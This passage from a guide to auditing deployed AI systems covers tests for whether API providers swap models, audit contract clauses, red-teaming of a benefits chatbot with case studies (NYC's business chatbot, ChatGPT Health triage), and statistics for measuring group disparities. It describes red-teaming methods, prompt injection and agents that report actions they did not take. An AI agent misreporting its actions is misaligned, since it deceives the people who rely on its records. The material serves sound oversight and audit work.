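The similarity of two answers is the number of positions where they have the same word or word fragment. If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets are about as similar as answers from the same set, so the difference in similarity is close to zero. The auditor rejects the claim that the model is the same if the difference is larger than chance would normally produce.

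In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected altered models in a median of 77.4% of trials, but it was much less effective at detecting one mild form of compression. The researchers then tested 31 services from nine providers in summer 2024, at a cost of less than $1 per test, and found that 11 differed from Meta's version. At the 5% false-positive rate set in the simulations, chance would account for only one or two of the 11. A difference doesn't prove bad faith, because a provider may compress a model to save money. But some services differed more from Meta's version than a completely different model would have.

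*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) later applied the test to unofficial resellers of commercial models, and reports that one reseller's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers distinguishable from the official ones. It cautions that a pass does not prove the reseller served the right model, since the test covers only the sampled prompts. *DiFR* (2025) describes a stricter approach that fixes the random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. The same model should then give nearly the same answer each time, which leaves a dishonest provider less room to substitute another one.

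An auditor of a hiring tool will rarely have a trusted copy of the vendor's model. Gao and colleagues' test can instead use earlier answers from the same service as its reference. The auditor can save a set of answers on the first day and repeat the prompts each month, although this detects only changes made after that day.

Hardware attestation would give stronger proof. A secure processor signs a record of which software it has loaded, and the auditor compares that record with the version tested. Brundage and colleagues include attestation in the highest of their four levels of assurance, a level they consider infeasible today. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried related technology for protected evaluations, but only on small systems not in production. Even with attestation, the auditor would need the decision logs to check whether a recruiter reads the output or ignores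 it.

### Specimen clauses for a hiring tool bought from a vendor

The vendor of a hiring tool typically holds the model, its release history and the raw scores, while the employer holds the applications, the thresholds it chose and the final decisions. An audit contract between the employer and the auditor does not bind the vendor, so the employer should either put the vendor's duties in the purchase contract or have all three parties sign one agreement.

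A lawyer would need to adapt these clauses to local law, and the numbers are illustrative:

1. **Scope.** The audit covers every automated and human step that determines which applicants a recruiter interviews, for everyone who applied between 1 January and 31 December.
2. **Versions.** The vendor lists each model version that served the employer in that period, with dates and file hashes. The employer lists each threshold and filter.
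3. **Standard.** The auditor lodges the measures, groups and pass marks with a neutral party before opening any outcome data, and the report explains every later change.
4. **Employer's evidence.** Within 15 business days, the employer provides all applications, final decisions and records of recruiters overruling the tool.
5. **Vendor's evidence.** Within the same time, the vendor provides raw scores, technical documents, the results of earlier bias tests and an account that runs the employer's live version. The auditor may submit up to 20,000 queries at no extra charge.
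6. **Equal treatment of queries.** The vendor processes the auditor's queries exactly as it processes the employer's. It does not inspect them, keep them or train on them without the auditor's consent.
7. **Unannounced tests.** The auditor may repeat any test through an ordinary account for 12 months, within agreed safeguards. The vendor will not enforce terms of service that forbid this.
8. **Secrets.** The auditor examines source code and model internals only in a secure room. The vendor may inspect material that leaves the room but may not monitor the tests.
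9. **Publication.** The employer and vendor have 15 business days to point out factual errors and trade secrets. They may not treat selection rates, error rates or the existence of a fault as secret. The auditor decides the final text and states where it has left something out.
10. **Regulators.** Nothing in the agreement prevents the auditor from giving any evidence to a regulator or court.
11. **Refusals and disputes.** A neutral expert settles disputes about access within ten business days. If either company still withholds evidence, the auditor says so in the report and treats the related claim as unproven.
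12. **Termination.** Neither company may end the audit because of its findings. If the audit ends early, the escrow holder pays for the work done and the auditor may publish the results so far.
13. **Expiry.** The vendor gives ten business days' notice of any update. The audit's conclusions lapse when the vendor changes the model or the employer changes a threshold or filter, until the auditor confirms that they still hold.

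A large employer can demand all of this before it signs the purchase contract, while the vendor still wants the sale. A firm with 50 staff probably can't, though it may do better if it negotiates jointly with the vendor's other customers. A small firm that has to choose should insist on the raw scores, the dates of each version and the auditor's right to publish. Together with the firm's own records of applications and decisions, these are enough for an auditor to measure the main differences between groups and report them even if the vendor objects.

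## Red-teaming a system that is in use

Once access is agreed, an auditor can look for ways the live system could hurt someone. Suppose a benefits agency's website has an AI assistant that tells people whether they qualify for help with food costs, which papers to send and by when. Some US states already have chatbots that answer questions about eligibility for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). AI models still make many mistakes in this kind of work. On Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), which tests how well models help people with SNAP, the US food-benefit programme, the top score in October 2026 was 76.9%.

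### From a list of harms to a fix

The red team first lists the possible harms and who would suffer them. If the assistant wrongly tells a mother that she doesn't qualify, she may never apply, and the agency will have no refusal on record. A man who gets the wrong appeal deadline may lose his right to appeal. A cleaner who follows the assistant's advice to leave out some of her earnings could later face a fraud investigation.

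Synapxe, Singapore's national health-technology agency, prioritised four risks for an assistant that answers the public's health questions: unsafe advice, malicious use, unfair treatment of groups, and answers that embarrass the organisation (AI Verify Foundation, *AIDX x Synapxe*, 2025). Embarrassment mainly hurts the agency, so a red team with limited time should probably test for it last.

The list determines whom to recruit. For the benefits assistant, the team needs a welfare adviser who knows the rules, people who have claimed the benefit, speakers of the languages that claimants use, and someone who understands the software. The agency should pay the claimants as it pays the other testers, and book experts' hours early. Changi General Hospital had an outside firm test a tool that summarises medical reports, and AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) lists getting continued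 help from busy specialists as a difficulty.

Each scenario describes a person, their circumstances and what they want to know. For example, a cleaner works between 15 and 30 hours a week and asks whether she must report an unusually good week. The welfare adviser writes down the correct answer, and the rule behind it, before anyone puts the question to the assistant, because the team may otherwise be tempted to accept a plausible but wrong answer. Real questions from the logs, with identifying details removed, make good scenarios. AIDX, the firm that tested Synapxe's assistant, found that artificial hostile prompts often did not resemble what users write.

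Testers start a new conversation for each attempt and save the exact prompt, the time, the system's version and the full answer. They work through the scripted scenarios first, then follow up on anything odd.

The team then grades each failure by what it could do to the person who relied on the answer. The benefits agency might use these grades:

| Grade | Possible effect on the claimant | Example | Who hears about it |
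|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Serious harm that is hard to undo | The assistant tells a family with no food that emergency help does not exist | The manager of the service, by phone, at once |
| High | Lost money or rights | It gives the wrong appeal deadline | The manager, the same day |
| Medium | Delay or wasted effort | It asks for a document the agency does not need | The product team, within a week |
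| Low | Confusion without loss | It answers in legal jargon | Readers of the final report |

AIDX used a different scale. An answer scored 5 if it declined an improper request and suggested a safe alternative, and 1 if it fully complied. That works for requests a system should refuse, but it would not detect a polite, wrong answer to an ordinary question, which is probably the greater danger at a benefits agency.

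In its account of the Synapxe test, the AI Verify Foundation warns that an average score of 4.9 out of 5 could still conceal critical risks. If 12 of 500 answers received the worst score and the rest were perfect, the average would still be 4.9.

Next, the team tries to reproduce each failure. A second tester repeats the scenario in, for example, ten new conversations, then changes one detail at a time to find what triggers the failure. A wrong answer that appears once in ten attempts still matters, because if 1,000 people a week ask that question, about 100 of them will get the wrong answer.

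Finally, the team reports the finding to someone who can correct the system or switch it off. The agency should name that person before testing starts. After the repair, the team repeats the original scenario and several similar ones, in case the developer fixed the problem only for the wording tested.

Most of the cost is people's time. The Synapxe project took about four weeks, including five days for the main tests, and the cloud computing cost about $221.

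### The live service or a faithful copy

A faithful copy of the live service has the same model, settings, filters and source documents but no connection to real cases, so testers can try dangerous scenarios on it without hurting anyone. However, testing a copy won't show whether a caseworker reads the messages the assistant passes on, or whether an alarm goes off when answers get worse. The copy may also differ from the live service in ways nobody has noticed.

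*Job Matching with Personalised Insights*, a 2026 case study from Singapore, shows what tests on a copy of a live system can miss. The recruitment website JobStreet uses a language model to tell candidates how well they fit an advertised job. The study reports that its parent group, SEEK, spent two working days setting up a test environment that cloned production conditions. AIDX invented the candidates, and SEEK paired them with real job advertisements, ran the tests and sent AIDX the results. No real candidate's data was at risk, but AIDX depended on SEEK for every output it judged. The tests also left out the separate system that decides which candidates get the feature, so they could not detect unfairness there.

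The safest plan is usually to look for failures in a copy of the system and then repeat a small, harmless sample of the tests on the live service. If the answers differ, the team has to find out why before it relies on the copy.

Developers can also release the real service quietly. The UK government's GOV.UK Chat answers questions about public services, including benefits. Over 18 months of pilots, more than 10,000 people asked it 26,000 questions (Government Digital Service, *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026). The AI Security Institute, a government body, also helped the developers red-team it (Government Digital Service, *Developing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026). The developers then added it to the GOV.UK app without publicity on 26 March 2026 and watched how people used it (Government Digital Service, *GOV.UK Chat launches*, 2026). A quiet release limits how many people a fault can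 reach, but those people are real users who may act on a wrong answer.

Testers who use a live service need to protect the people who depend on it. Every test account should carry a mark that staff and connected databases can detect but the assistant cannot, in case the mark changes the assistant's answers. The agency can then keep the test cases out of its statistics and any future training data, and delete them afterwards.

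Tests must also not affect real cases. A fictitious claimant must not take the last appointment, trigger a payment or push a real family down the queue. The team should limit how many questions it sends per hour and test at quiet times.

The team should agree in advance when to stop the test, for example if a real person's data appears, a test case reaches a caseworker who doesn't know about the exercise, or the service slows down for other users. Any tester should be able to stop the test, but only one named person should be able to restart it.

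If a tester discovers that the assistant is giving everyone the wrong appeal deadline, she can't wait for a report due in six weeks. She needs the number of a manager who is on duty throughout the test and has authority to switch off the feature. She should also have a second person to call if the manager doesn't respond within an hour.

### When the system can take actions

An AI agent might change a claimant's address, submit a form or cancel a claim, as well as answer questions. A tester then has to check what the agent did as well as what it wrote, by comparing the records before and after each attempt. The agent could write "I've updated your address" after changing the right record, changing someone else's or doing nothing.

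She also needs to see the steps in between, such as which records the agent opened and which instructions it sent to other software. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* says that checks on intermediate steps become necessary with agents. An agent might reach the right result after reading ten other people's files, and checking only the result would miss that.

AI agents make stop conditions more urgent because one could send 200 letters before a tester finishes reading the first. The controls should be automatic and include a limit on the number of actions, a block on real payments, and a stop switch that the team has tested before the exercise. Testers should try irreversible actions only in a copy of the system. On the live service, they should take only actions they can undo, and only on records they created.

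Singapore has begun to try this kind of testing. In July 2025 its digital regulator expanded its testing scheme to cover agents, data leaks and prompt injection, according to Siew (2025) in *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents, detect prompt injections*. In prompt injection, a system obeys instructions in text that it was only supposed to read. In August 2025 the government and Google began a trial, lasting about four months, of agents that operate a computer. They chose three uses with different levels of risk, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents*.

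### Singapore's testing pilot

Singapore's scheme grew out of the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit belonging to the regulator, brought together 17 organisations that used generative AI and 16 specialist testing firms. The systems included a tool for screening job candidates, the hospital's report summariser and Synapxe's health assistant. Sixteen of the 17 systems were already live, though seven were in beta or had only a limited group of users, according to the participant list in *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*.

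The testers seldom used ready-made test questions, except to check public-facing systems for harmful content. Most wrote questions for each system, and many added red-teaming or simulations of unusual cases. They relied mainly on human reviewers and other language models to judge the answers. The foundation considers AI judges necessary because people can't read every answer, but it wants humans to check them.

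The pilot is good evidence that outsiders can test live systems in a reasonable time, but weaker evidence of their independence, because the deployers took part by choice and some picked their own tester. AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025) reports that AIDX built its hostile prompts for one public-sector chatbot from 68 examples the customer supplied. Such examples are useful, but they tend to reflect problems the customer already knows about. The Synapxe case study describes the tests in detail but omits the assistant's scores, so readers can copy the method without learning how safe the assistant was.

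The pilot became a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that the programme had supported tests of 30 applications by May 2026, and that its latest group of 13 included a hiring agent and a chatbot that gives junior doctors clinical guidance. That month Singapore announced a programme to accredit testers, which pilot participants had asked for.

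### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners follow local rules. Reporters at The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, tested it without an invitation, asking the kind of question that a landlord or restaurant owner might ask. *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2026), a reprint of their March 2024 investigation, reports that the chatbot said landlords could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers, restaurants could refuse cash, and employers could take workers' tips. All three answers were wrong, apart from narrow exceptions. The reporters found similar errors in other languages.

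The chatbot once correctly told a reporter that landlords had to accept vouchers, but when ten of her colleagues asked the same question, it told all of them that landlords did not. A tester who had asked only once might have recorded a pass. Expert knowledge also helped find errors. Rosalind Black, a housing director at a legal-aid charity, tried the chatbot herself after The Markup told her about its tests. She found more errors, including a claim that landlords could legally lock tenants out.

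New York City left its AI chatbot online and added a warning not to treat its answers as legal or professional advice (Offenhartz, *New York City’s AI chatbot*, 2024). Reporters then asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, and it said yes (The Markup, *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*, 2024).

The New York City Comptroller, the city's elected auditor, tested the chatbot again for the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), using ordinary questions and questions that the press had reported as problems. The chatbot refused to answer a question about restaurant rubbish, then answered it in detail when the auditors repeated it. It gave no useful answer about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" but answered when they wrote "5 year old kid". The auditors warned that such failures could most affect people with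 learning disabilities or limited English.

The technology office replied that more than 95% of the chatbot's answers were accurate, but it had divided by the number of question-and-answer pairs on record instead of the number of questions people asked. The Comptroller divided by the number of questions and calculated an accuracy of 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. The auditors stressed that 71% of user ratings were negative, but this is weak evidence. Only 70 people left a rating over two months in which users asked more than 2,200 questions, and unhappy users may be more likely to leave one.

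In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it cost about half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Mamdani's spokesperson said that a member of his transition team had seen the reporting and suggested that cutting the chatbot could save money. The reporters had found serious, repeatable faults, but they had no power over the service, and it stayed online for another 22 months.

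### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health advice to the public, on 7 January 2026. Two days later a team of doctors and researchers, mostly from New York, began testing it through its ordinary web page. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports 960 responses to 60 written patient cases, each in 16 versions. Three physicians had decided how urgently each patient needed care. The team prompted the system to choose one of four levels, from staying at home to going to the emergency department.

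In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, ChatGPT Health judged the case less urgent than the physicians did and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. News coverage repeated the figure of 52%, but all 64 responses came from two medical scenarios, so it doesn't mean that the system misses half of all emergencies. Worsening asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, for the other five. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke, the system missed none in 128 responses.

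Changing one detail in a prompt about a patient with suicidal thoughts revealed another fault. When the prompt described only symptoms and history, all 16 responses included a banner linking to a crisis line. When the researchers added normal laboratory results, none of the 16 did. A developer can act on a finding this specific without knowing how often the fault occurs.

OpenAI said the study did not reflect typical use, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT Health under fire after study finds major failures in emergency detection*. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives this some support. The study's prompt required the system to answer with a letter and did not allow it to ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave five other models an asthma case of their own, 25 times requiring a letter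 and 25 times allowing a free answer. Three of the models recommended emergency care between 0 and 6 times when they had to choose a letter, and all 25 times when they could answer freely.

The effect did not always go in that direction. When the researchers gave six models the four original emergency cases, 17% of responses failed with the original prompt and 50% failed with free text. In every free-text failure, the model had recommended same-day care, which the judges had to score as "within 24 to 48 hours", the closest option on the scale.

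Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so their results can't rule out faults in it. The asthma failure is still a real fault, because the system repeated it in 28 of 32 responses. But the failure rate depends heavily on how testers ask and score the question, so a red team should test the format that users see and keep the full answers.

These results also don't carry over to other products. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for a tool for doctors in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*. Newer models may also do better. In a November 2026 study of breathing problems, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency in 4 of 50 high-risk responses.

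### What a clean result shows

Suppose a team puts 300 questions to the benefits assistant and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, and the trials are independent, the probability of a clean result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If a red team runs 300 trials of an assistant and finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. A higher rate would probably have produced at least one failure, but a rate just below 1% is still compatible with the result. At 1%, the assistant would fail 10,000 times in a million uses. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of failure-free trials, so the team would need about 30,000 such trials to lower it to one failure in 10,000 uses.

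The bound is much weaker for a smaller group. If only 30 of the 300 questions were in Spanish, the upper bound for Spanish speakers is about 10%. The calculation also assumes that the graders notice every failure. If they notice only half, the overall bound doubles to 2%.

The trials must also be a random sample of real use. The 128 clean responses from ChatGPT Health would put an upper bound of 2.3% on the failure rate if they were independent, but they were variations on four scenarios. If each scenario counts as one trial, the bound is about 53%. Even that assumes the researchers picked the scenarios at random from all emergencies, but they chose textbook cases.

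Red-teamers choose inputs they expect to cause failures, so their results don't show how often a system fails in ordinary use. Twenty failures in 100 hostile attempts don't mean that 20% of claimants get bad answers. If 300 attempts all fail to break the system, its failure rate in ordinary use could still be above 1%, because the testers may have overlooked a common situation. The New York City Comptroller acknowledged that its test results were "not projectable" to the whole system.

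An auditor can still use the logs to estimate how often a fault occurs. Suppose the red team finds that the assistant often miscalculates income for people with two jobs. The auditor searches the logs and finds that 4% of conversations involve someone with two jobs, and that the assistant gets half of a random sample of those wrong. The fault then affects about 2% of all conversations.

### Red-teaming for show

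An organisation can use red-teaming to look careful without learning much. It can choose friendly testers, give them two days, exclude the riskiest topics and then announce that experts attacked the system thousands of times. Even when an honest team finds no problem, the organisation can overstate the result by claiming that the system is safe.

A claim that a system has been red-teamed may mean little, as New York City's chatbot shows. When the Comptroller recommended red-teaming the chatbot, the technology office replied that it already did so and supplied a one-page summary of a 2023 test as evidence. The auditors could not tell from the summary whether anyone had tested for wrong or inconsistent answers, or how often testing took place. The test may have been adequate, but outsiders had no way to check.

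A trustworthy report states who tested the system, which version they tested, how many hours they spent, and which topics they left out. It lists every failure graded critical or high and, once publication is safe, includes enough of the conversation for someone else to reproduce the failure. The testers, not the organization being audited, should choose at least some of the scenarios.

An agency's response to the findings is harder to fake than the test itself. Before the test, the agency should write down which results would make it suspend the assistant, such as a critical failure that a second tester can reproduce. If it can't name any, there is little reason to pay for the test. Afterwards, a named manager should answer each serious finding with a repair date or a reason for not fixing it, and testers who did not work on the repair should check it with newly worded prompts.

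## Measuring group differences from live records

To find out whether a system treats one group worse in everyday use, an auditor has to count what happened to the people it has already assessed. Her answer depends on which results she counts, and live records leave out much of the information she needs.

### Which measure to use

Some measures compare how often each group gets the favourable result. Others compare how often the system is wrong, so the auditor also needs to know the correct answer for each person, such as whether a patient had sepsis. In the table, a "true case" is someone who has what the system is meant to detect, and the system "flags" anyone it predicts to be a true case.

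| Measure | Formula, for each group | Decisions it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | People who got the favourable result ÷ people considered | Jobs, loans and other benefits, especially when nobody knows how the people refused would have done |
| Impact ratio | The group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's selection rate | The same decisions, as a quick screen |
| False positive rate | Flagged people who are not true cases ÷ everyone who is not a true case | Fraud checks and police stops, where a wrongful flag does the harm |
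| False negative rate | True cases the system did not flag ÷ all true cases | Sepsis alerts and care programmes, where the harm falls on people the system misses |
| Calibration | True cases among people with a given score ÷ the number that score predicts (1 is perfect) | Loan pricing and triage, where staff read the score as a probability |

In lending, a true case is someone who would repay, so the false negative rate is the share of creditworthy applicants the lender refuses. Researchers use the term "equal opportunity" when false negative rates are equal across groups, and "equalised odds" when false positive rates are equal too. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* describes choosing between measures as a policy decision, because the trade-offs in critical care differ from those in routine screening.

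The choice of measure matters because a system can pass one and fail another. Suppose a benefits agency's system scores each claim high or low. A high score means a 60% chance that the agency has overpaid, a low score means a 10% chance, and the agency investigates every claim with a high score.

| | 1,000 younger claimants | 1,000 older claimants |
|---|---|---|
| High scores | 400, including 240 overpaid | 200, including 120 overpaid |
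| Low scores | 600, including 60 overpaid | 800, including 80 overpaid |
| False positive rate | 160 of 700, or 23% | 80 of 800, or 10% |
| False negative rate | 60 of 300, or 20% | 80 of 200, or 40% |

The scores are calibrated, since 60% of high-scoring claims and 10% of low-scoring ones are overpaid in both groups. Yet a younger person with a correct claim is more than twice as likely to face an investigation, because overpayment is more common among younger claimants (30% against 20%). In 2016 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a calibrated score cannot have equal false positive and false negative rates across groups unless the groups have the same underlying rate or the predictions are perfect.

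ProPublica reporters examining risk scores in Florida found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to get a higher-risk label. The company behind the scores replied that a given score meant much the same for both groups, and both claims could be true at once.

The benefits agency could equalise the false positive rates by setting a different threshold for each age group. But it would then treat two claims with the same score differently, which may be unlawful. It seems better to judge the system mainly on whichever type of mistake does more damage.

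### The four-fifths rule

The EEOC (2024), the US regulator for discrimination at work, sets out the four-fifths rule in guidelines from 1978. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, which the employer must justify.

Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can still count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap might not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if a special recruitment drive made the applicant pool unusual.

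A ratio can also mislead when selection is very common or very rare. If an employer selects 98% of men and 80% of women, the impact ratio is 0.82, which passes, although women are ten times as likely to be turned down. If it selects 2.0% of men and 1.5% of women, the ratio is 0.75, which fails, although the rates differ by only half a percentage point. In fraud detection, where the favourable result is not being investigated, rates of 99% and 98% give a ratio of 0.99 even though one group is investigated at twice the rate of the other. An auditor should therefore publish the rates as well as the ratio, and for rare, harmful decisions should compare how often the system flags each group.

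The rule is losing its official backing in the US. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Uniform Guidelines reflect an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that the government's personnel office removed references to them from those regulations on 31 July. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines from January 2027 and sent the proposal to the White House for review.

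But employers still have good reason to calculate the ratio. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) points out that rescission would not change Title VII itself, so private plaintiffs and state agencies could still sue over a hiring tool with an adverse impact. New York City's rules on hiring tools also require impact ratios, though they set no pass mark.

### Confidence intervals and small groups

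Suppose an employer selects 180 of 600 applicants from group A (30%) and 88 of 400 from group B (22%). The impact ratio is 0.22 ÷ 0.30, or 0.73. Nobody doubts last year's counts, but the auditor wants to know whether the same process would produce a similar gap with other applicants. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the underlying ratio, using a method that captures the true value about 95% of the time. The calculation uses logarithms, so that halving and doubling count as equal steps:

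Standard error = √(1/88 − 1/400 + 1/180 − 1/600) ≈ 0.113

Lower limit = 0.733 ÷ e^(1.96 × 0.113) ≈ 0.59

Upper limit = 0.733 × e^(1.96 × 0.113) ≈ 0.92

The whole interval is below 1, so there is a clear difference between the groups, but it includes 0.8, so it is uncertain whether the four-fifths rule was breached. With the same rates and proportions, the employer would need about 6,500 applicants before the upper limit fell below 0.8.

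Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, count a gap as adverse impact if the ratio is below 0.8 and a z-test gives a result of at least 1.96. The z-test divides the gap by the amount that chance would typically produce. Here, 0.268 is the selection rate for both groups together:

z = (0.30 − 0.22) ÷ √(0.268 × 0.732 × (1/600 + 1/400)) ≈ 2.8

Group B meets both conditions. This is consistent with the interval, because the z-test shows only that the two rates differ, not that the true ratio is below 0.8. Lawyers for the employer and for the applicants could each quote one of these results, so the report should give both.

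If the system selects 9 of 40 applicants from another group, that group's impact ratio against group A is 0.75, almost the same as group B's, but the standard error is 0.30 and the interval runs from 0.42 to 1.35. The system might select this group less than half as often as group A or a third more often, so the result doesn't show which of the two it favors.

When a group is small, a statistical test can detect only an extreme gap. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates, for each group size, the smallest disparity that would reach statistical significance. In the invented case, the z-test would detect a gap for the group of 40 only if the employer selected six or fewer of them, a ratio of 0.5 or lower. Detecting a ratio of 0.75 would take nearly 200 applicants from the group. At 40 applicants a year, that would take almost five years, and the vendor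 would probably have updated the model by then.

Software that estimates uncertainty by resampling the records can mislead when a group is very small. If a group has four applicants and none was selected, every resample also has no selections, so the software reports a selection rate of exactly zero with no uncertainty. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that confidence intervals from resampling are unreliable for extremely small samples.

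*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends reporting each group's size, raw gap and interval, along with the smallest effect the audit could have detected. It also recommends labelling a group "unresolved" when the numbers are too small, which is more accurate than recording a pass. The auditor can collect data for longer or combine similar groups, though combining them may hide a problem that affects only one. She can also examine other evidence, such as which features the system uses and how they relate to group membership. If a system deducts points for a foreign degree, for example, she can see who is likely to be disadvantaged without data on 200 applicants.

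### Testing many groups

An audit that checks many groups will find some gaps by chance. New York City's rules, in DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), require ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for every combination of the two. In the notice's example, these sets have two, seven and fourteen categories. Comparing the most selected category in each set with the others takes 20 comparisons. If the system were fair and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The tests overlap, so this figure is only a guide. Adding four age bands would turn the fourteen combinations into 56, and most would have few people in them.

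The four-fifths rule ignores chance, so it easily produces false alarms in small samples, as *AgentFairBench* (2026) observes. In the city's example, 7 of 17 Native American women were selected and their ratio was 0.789, just below the 0.8 threshold. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The benchmark group's high selection rate can also be due to chance. In another of the city's examples, with 168 applicants, a group of 16 Hispanic men and a group of four Pacific Islander men tied for the highest rate.

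*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) instead divides by the rate of a group designated as privileged. An auditor could report this ratio alongside the legal one, using a large reference group that she names in advance. She would also have to check for ratios above 1, which would mean that the reference group was worse off.

New York City lets auditors leave out the ratio for any category with less than 2% of the data, as long as they publish its size and rate and justify the omission. A percentage cutoff is a poor test of whether a group is too small to measure reliably. An auditor could leave out a group of 15,000 among a million applicants, although its rate is easy to measure, but would have to include a group of 15 among 500.

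A better approach is to correct for the number of tests. Bommasani and colleagues use the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of findings that are false. The auditor ranks the p-values (the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large) from smallest to largest. With 20 tests and a 5% limit, she compares the smallest with 0.0025, the next with 0.005, and so on up to 0.05. She then finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, and counts that gap and every gap with a smaller p-value as findings.

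Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real differences harder to prove. Group B's gap, with a p-value of about 0.005, would no longer count as statistically significant if that p-value were the smallest of 20 and none of the others met its limit. In the hiring study, the correction cut the share of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%, and against Hispanic applicants from 6.1% to 0.8%. The researchers note that the uncorrected figures may still matter, because a regulator can choose to investigate only the employers whose results look bad. The sensible compromise is to exempt the few main comparisons that the auditor pre-registered and apply the correction to all the others.

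### Outcomes that nobody observed

A lender learns whether someone repays only if it gives them a loan. Suppose it accepts 88 of group B's 400 applicants, and 80 repay. To calculate the false negative rate, the share of creditworthy applicants who were refused, the auditor needs to know how many of the 312 people the lender refused would have repaid. The rate is 0% if none would have and about 80% (312 ÷ 392) if all would have, and the records are compatible with anything in between. Data on accepted applicants alone can't reveal the creditworthy people the lender turned away, and *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls looking only at those applicants naive.

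The same problem arises with bail, medical care and hiring. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) used a firm's records that showed the demographics of every applicant but showed offers and hires only for those interviewed. Selection rates avoid the problem because they don't depend on later outcomes, but they can't show whether the people refused were worse risks.

Statistical methods can make up for part of the missing repayment data on rejected applicants. If the lender accepted one in four applicants with a certain income and credit history, the auditor can count each accepted person as four applicants. This works if the records contain everything that influenced both the decision and repayment, and if the lender accepted at least some applicants of every kind. It fails if loan officers relied on unrecorded impressions from interviews.

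In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) develop this approach for auditors who want to know whether a fairer model exists. They also show that an auditor can do without the assumption for some measures, and can in certain cases construct an alternative model that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes were. That would be useful in a dispute like Upstart's, but their software and practical applications are still in development.

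The most direct remedy is to accept some people at random. The lender could approve 50 randomly chosen group B applicants from just below its threshold. If each loan is $2,000 and a fifth of the borrowers default without repaying anything, the lender would lose $20,000 before counting interest from the others. It would learn their repayment rate to within about 11 percentage points, but nothing about applicants far below the threshold.

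Smaller loans cost less, but *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) notes that someone who repays a small loan may still default on a larger one. Little evidence exists on how much random decisions cost in practice. *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulation of debt collection, found that making 8% of decisions partly at random lowered the system's performance score by about 0.5%, but it did not measure the full effect on cash.

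Fraud investigators have a similar reason to check some claims at random. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) explains that insurers who investigate only suspicious claims can draw the wrong conclusions about what fraud looks like. Random checks burden honest claimants, so the agency should keep them short and continue payments in the meantime. Some decisions can't be randomised. For example, a hospital can't withhold treatment from patients it believes are septic to see whether the model was right.

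### Biased outcomes and missing applicants

Even a complete record of outcomes may be biased. If police patrol one district more heavily, they will record more offences there, and a model that predicts more offences there will appear accurate. The care-management algorithm had the same kind of flaw because it relied on cost. Error rates and calibration both inherit this bias because they are calculated on the assumption that the recorded outcomes are true.

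The auditor can repeat the analysis with an outcome that depends less on the suspect judgement, such as sales figures instead of managers' ratings, or illness instead of cost. If no such outcome exists, she can have two assessors review a random sample of cases without seeing the score or the person's group. At half an hour per case for each assessor, 200 cases would take 200 hours of assessor time. The assessors may share the original decision-makers' prejudices, especially if they come from the same organisation.

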